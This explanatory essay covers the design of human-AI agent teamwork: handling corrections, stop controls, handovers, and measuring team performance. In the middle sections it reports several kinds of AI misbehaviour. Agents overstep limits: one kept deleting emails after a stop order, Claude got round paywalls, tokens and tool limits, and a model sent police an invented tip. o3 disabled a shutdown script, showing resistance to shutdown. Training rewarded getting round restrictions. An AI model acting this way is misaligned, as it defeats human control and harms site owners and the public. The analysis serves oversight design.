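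In October 2025 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether reasoning models could use new information that arrived while they were working on mathematics and programming problems. Models that did well when the problem stayed the same sometimes did much worse when it changed, with performance falling by as much as 60% if the update came late. Some models did worse because, after the update, they treated reasoning that was still sound as doubtful.

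Another 2025 experiment, led by Philippe Laban at Microsoft, gave 15 models the same instructions either in one message or spread over several. Their performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to make early assumptions about missing details and then keep relying on them. Collecting all the instructions into a single message and starting again worked much better.

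Developers have since replaced these models, and neither experiment involved an agent halfway through work for a real customer. The results still suggest that after a correction, the agent should write out the full revised task, list the finished steps that the correction affects, and wait briefly for an objection. This takes about a minute and lets the person check whether the agent has understood the correction before it redoes anything.

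### Stopping and handing over

Stopping an agent can leave a task partly done. If it is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and someone stops it after 400, neither database is complete. The designer can have it move records in small batches and either finish or undo the current batch before stopping. The agent also has to stop any other agents it has started and cancel any jobs it has scheduled.

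Makers of industrial machinery distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is carrying, so the controlled stop is often safer, but someone with a hand caught in the machine may need the power cut immediately. Software agents could offer the same choice, with one button to stop now and another to stop at the next safe point.

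People should be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described asking an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until told. The inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space, and the summary omitted the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. Yue messaged it from a phone to stop, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer and ended the program.

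Both of Yue's controls existed only as text for the model to read. Software could have blocked deletion until Yue approved it, and a separate stop control on the phone could have ended the program without involving the model. Tests by the research group Palisade in 2025 provide another reason for a separate control. In some runs, OpenAI's o3 model disabled a script that was about to shut it down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The set-up was artificial and the model still had problems to finish, but agents at work usually have unfinished tasks too.

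After an agent is stopped, someone has to take over its work. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers in a simulator resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds, so a system that allows only the average time would rush many of them. Taking over a half-finished spreadsheet or program may take much longer, because the person also has to understand what the agent was doing.

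To hand over work usefully, an agent has to prepare before the person needs to take over. It can keep a running note of what it has finished, what is half-done and what it is waiting for. The note should include any promises the agent has made, because a customer who was promised a refund on Tuesday will expect it whoever is doing the work. When the person hands the job back, the agent has to check what they changed rather than resume from its own last note.

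### Working around a restriction

When no person is there to intervene, an agent has to recognise from a restriction that it should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude failed to do this. During tests and the company's own use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

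Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal in the cases it has found. These cases show that a capable agent may treat a limit as a problem to solve, though not how often this happens.

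In another case, someone told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of an online form. It submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. The agent had the right rule but misjudged which step was last. Software that blocked it from submitting forms would have prevented the mistake without relying on its judgement.

The same model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on web pages. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The calculation of *T* does not allow for such a delay, because it assumes that the next report will reveal a mistake.

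Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. The new protections blocked all the reported cases in testing, but that is weak evidence that they would block workarounds nobody has seen yet.

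The company is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, and removing or fixing training tasks that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. If a task gives credit only for a finished result, an agent scores higher by working around an obstacle than by stopping to report it. Developers can instead give credit for correctly reporting that a job can't be done within the limits. Too much credit for this would produce an agent that gives up over minor problems, such as a slow-loading page, so the training also needs obstacles that the agent should get past.

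## Testing whether the human-agent team works better

Status messages, shared plans and requests for approval take up people's time, and so does an agent that stops at an obstacle and reports it. Designers who add these features need to test whether they improve the work as a whole.

### What to measure

Speed is the easiest thing to measure, but a fast team can also be careless, or helpless when the agent fails. For the clerk and the invoice-checking agent, a fuller test could include these measures:

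| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the result | Someone who doesn't know which design produced the work checks a sample | Checkers may prefer work that looks polished |
| Time to finish | From the arrival of the invoices to the last payment | It leaves out corrections made weeks later |
| Waiting | Minutes when the clerk can't continue without the agent, and the reverse | An idle agent costs much less than an idle clerk |
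| Human attention | The clerk's minutes on the job, and the number of interruptions | A low figure may mean that the clerk has stopped checking |
| Errors caught | Plant known mistakes and count how many the clerk finds, along with false alarms | People look harder when they expect a test |
| Recovery after failure | Switch the agent off without warning and time the return to normal | A rehearsed failure is easier than a strange one |
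| Skill kept | Have the clerk do the job without the agent every few months | The test itself gives the clerk some practice |

People's impressions of how fast they work are a poor substitute for timing them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people have probably not become better at estimating their own speed.

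An experiment lasting an afternoon can't measure the loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in 2025 on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so something else may explain part of the drop.

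### What to compare the team with

The designer can compare the team's performance with that of the person alone to see whether the agent helps, and with that of the agent alone to see whether the person adds anything. Learning whether the coordination features help requires a third comparison, in which the same person works with the same agent without those features.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 200 invoices to check, and the clerk needs 40 minutes to correct each wrong payment. The plain agent lists all 200 invoices beside a button that approves everything, while the coordinating agent asks about the invoices it can't settle.

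| | Clerk alone | Agent alone | Clerk with plain agent | Clerk with coordinating agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes to finish | 400 | 20 | 45 | 75 |
| Clerk's minutes on the job | 400 | 0 | 25 | 55 |
| Wrong payments | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Clerk's minutes correcting them | 120 | 240 | 200 | 40 |
| Clerk's minutes in total | 520 | 240 | 225 | 95 |

The team with the plain agent finishes half an hour sooner but makes four more wrong payments. Once the clerk has corrected them, that team has taken more than twice as much of the clerk's time as the other team. A manager who timed only the original work would miss this and choose the plain agent. The plain agent would save the clerk time only if each correction took less than seven and a half minutes.

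The plain agent cuts the clerk's total time by more than half compared with the clerk working alone, and a company that made only this comparison would be pleased. The agent-alone column shows that the clerk's 25 minutes of approving invoices prevented only one mistake.

### What happens when people get an agent

Most experiments test whether adding AI helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

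To compare experiments that measured different things, they used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

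The 2024 analysis found that the outcome depended heavily on which of them that was. When people were better alone, adding AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46), but when AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI to it (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
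| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who is bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, doesn't know which of the AI's answers to overrule, and so overrules some of the right ones.

This is strong evidence about a narrow kind of teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. The teams in those experiments did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

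In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both comparisons. This fits the idea behind interdependence analysis, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The researchers looked at many characteristics of the experiments, and they treat these patterns as ideas to test.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the negative averages. Of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis, only 171 came with a measurement of AI alone, so more than 90% can't show whether the person added anything. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Comparing the team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, also sets the standard slightly too high, because the higher measured average is partly luck. Even if the two are equally good, one will come out ahead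 in a small experiment. In a workplace, nobody may know beforehand which would do better alone.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, instead compared an agent with a human colleague. They had 2,234 people spend 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's report, some with another person and some with an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Both partners could write and edit the text, choose or generate pictures, and chat, but only people could submit an ad. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had until afterwards.

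People working with an agent submitted 50% more ads per person. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Their ads were also more alike. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them almost five million times. Overall, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

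The 50% figure is per person. A pair of people counts as two workers, so at these rates the pair still submitted about a third more ads in 40 minutes than one person with an agent. An employer paying by the hour would prefer the agent, but one with a deadline and two people free might prefer the pair. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so part of the difference could be the time two strangers spend reaching agreement.

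Another choice favoured the human pairs. Ju and Aral left out 83 sessions, 14% of the human pairs, in which one partner dropped out or ran out of time. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of collaboration, but the risk that a colleague disappears halfway through is a real drawback of working with people.

The recordings of how people worked matter more for coordination. People working with an agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs. Friendly and personal messages were associated with higher productivity in human pairs, but with lower productivity and worse ads when people worked with an agent. Messages about the task were associated with better ads in the human-agent pairs. People chose what to write, so the messages may not have caused these results. Still, designers who base an agent on human teamwork should consider that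 a habit that helps two people work together can fail to help a person and an agent, or even make their work worse.

### Tests of the coordination itself

To test a coordination feature, researchers have to vary that feature while keeping the agent's other abilities the same. Some of the experiments already described did roughly this. The Blocks World for Teams experiment varied how much the agent did after each command, the Chaski experiment varied who decided what the robot fetched, and *Assistance or Disruption?* varied whether a coding assistant spoke up and showed its activity. Each had 16 to 24 participants, and none found a clear difference in how fast the teams finished.

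*Collaborative Gym* (2024) describes a workspace that a person and a language-model agent share. The researchers recruited people who needed to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write a survey of earlier research. Users preferred the work of the best collaborative agents to that of fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the surveys. Most studies leave out this comparison with the agent alone. But people may favour a travel plan because they helped to write it, and they know things about their own holiday that no autonomous agent could find out.

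The researchers also tested one coordination feature separately. In one session, the person and the agent had to take turns, and in the other, either could act at any time. Every participant did the turn-taking session first, so they had already practised with the agent by the second session. That practice alone could raise the scores for acting freely. The researchers could have avoided this problem by having half the participants start with each version.

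*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) is also about the design of the agent, since every participant worked with one and the researchers varied its personality. But its recommendations don't come from observing a workplace.

Hardly any experiment compares a design drawn from field observation with one that wasn't, though that comparison would best test Bradshaw's proposal. Chaski's designers drew on published studies of human teams, but tested Chaski against a robot that waited for orders. The builders of OCAMS spent months observing flight controllers, but compared the new way of working with the old one, not with a tool designed by other engineers from the manual.

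A proper test would be expensive. Suppose several design teams each build an interface for the same agent and the same office. Half spend two weeks watching the staff, while the others spend that time improving their prototypes. Staff then use each design, and people who don't know which team built it grade the results. One team of each kind wouldn't be enough, however many staff took part, because any difference might come from the designers' skill. With eight teams of each kind, the researchers would have to pay for 16 designs for a single comparison, which probably explains why nobody has published such a test.

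### How much of the un-Fitts list still holds

Whether anyone should pay for that test depends partly on how much future agents will need people. In 2002 Robert Hoffman and colleagues published what they called the un-Fitts list, a reply to the 1951 list of what people and machines each do better. Bradshaw's 2004 chapter relied on the same view of machines. In plain words, the half of the list about machines was:

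| Machines' limits | What they need people to do |
| --- | --- |
| They have little sensitivity to context | Keep them in line with the context |
| They have little sensitivity to change, and recognise only the anomalies their categories allow for | Keep them stable as the world varies |
| They adapt poorly to change | Repair their categories |
| They have no awareness that their model of the world is only a model | Keep the model in line with the world |

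The list fitted the software of 2002, which could handle only the categories its programmers had given it. A rescheduling program with no category for floods would treat a flooded station as an ordinary delay. A language model can read about the flood in a message and work out how it affects the trains, so this limit has largely gone.

The strongest evidence of generality comes from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the doubling time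 by less than 10% but found that errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Sensitivity to context is harder to judge from these tasks, because a task with a checkable answer usually comes with most of the context it needs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks involved no interaction with other agents, a difference from real work that METR itself had listed. The November update included some tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

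Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own work. The tasks, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), range from graphic design to planning research, and the models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. In October the two leading models averaged 65% of the marks. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that does this is a poor choice for checking its own results, so somebody else still has to check them for errors.

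Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. So models with similar benchmark scores can differ in ways that colleagues would notice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes one such difference in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

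Companies' internal data also suggest that agents can reliably complete only shorter tasks than benchmarks indicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark estimates at the same success rate are more than 30 times as long, partly because experts do familiar work faster than METR's testers did.

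The ShellBench test gave agents everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, chats and out-of-date information. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that they failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. A model may be able to explain why schools close at three but still not use that knowledge when it schedules a meeting.

The un-Fitts list treated low sensitivity to context as one limit, but agents now have two problems. They sometimes miss information they could have found, as with the school run, and better models will probably do this less. They also lack information that nobody wrote down, such as what a manager agreed to on the phone. An agent with a better model can notice that something is missing and ask, but it still needs a person who knows the answer and a way to reach them.

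### Whether stronger agents need less coordination design

Some of this evidence suggests that coordination design will matter less as agents improve. If AI does better alone at more tasks, more teams will resemble the one spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the person made the result worse. Each approval step takes time to build and wait for, and it gives someone a chance to overrule a correct answer. On this view, the sensible plan is to hand over whole jobs as soon as agents can do them and spend the design budget on better agents.

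Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods took the opposite position in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), which lists as a myth the idea that achieving full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate. Johnson and Vera developed the argument in *No AI Is an Island* (2019) and called for "teaming intelligence", the knowledge and skills a machine needs to manage its dependence on others. As agents improve, people give them longer jobs, which affect more of their colleagues' work. For example, an agent that spends two days rewriting a payment system will probably change something that another team relies on, while correcting one function may affect nobody else.

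Longer jobs are more likely to need something only a person knows. For a rough calculation, suppose that each step has a 2% chance of depending on such knowledge, independently of the others. A job of ten steps then has an 18% chance of including at least one such step, while a job of 200 steps has a 98% chance. Making the agent better at the other steps doesn't change these figures, but it does make people more willing to give it the longer job.

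The meta-analyses can't settle the matter. They can show whether the person adds anything only when a person and an AI can each do the task alone, but Johnson and Vera expect coordination to matter most on tasks that neither could do without the other. The evidence for coordination design is limited too, since it is mostly argument and case studies of systems much weaker than today's. Its supporters could also easily blame poor coordination for every failure of a stronger agent, even when the agent simply made a mistake.

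ShellBench ran the same models in different software environments, which determine what data and tools an agent can use. The choice of model usually affected scores more than the environment did, but the environment mattered more for strong models than for weak ones. One model, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56% in one environment and 38.1% in another. This suggests that a strong agent's surroundings can make a large difference to its performance, although the test changed the agent's software and not how it worked with colleagues.

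The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Taking the clerk out of a step that the agent does better is itself a decision about coordination, and the clerk then needs another way to find out what happened and to stop the agent. Both sides can also agree that approving every result is a waste once the agent is better than the approver. Their predictions differ mainly for long jobs:

| | If stronger agents need less coordination design | If they need as much or more |
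| --- | --- | --- |
| Short jobs with few ties to other work | Coordination features stop making a difference | The same |
| Long jobs that affect several people | The benefit of the features shrinks with each new model | The benefit stays or grows as people hand over larger jobs |
| The failures that remain | Ordinary mistakes, which become rarer | Work that is correct in itself but clashes with someone else's |
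| Leaving the agent to work alone | Gives the best results on more and more jobs | Gives the best results only where nobody else holds information it needs |

A company could test these predictions on its own work. For a random half of its long jobs, it could switch off the agent's questions and progress reports, but keep the approvals that prevent serious harm. It could then count the mistakes and the hours people spent on each job. One round would show whether the features help with the current model. The company would have to repeat the test each time it changed models, and let the jobs get longer as they normally would. If the jobs stayed the same length, the features would probably seem to matter less with each new model, whichever side was right.
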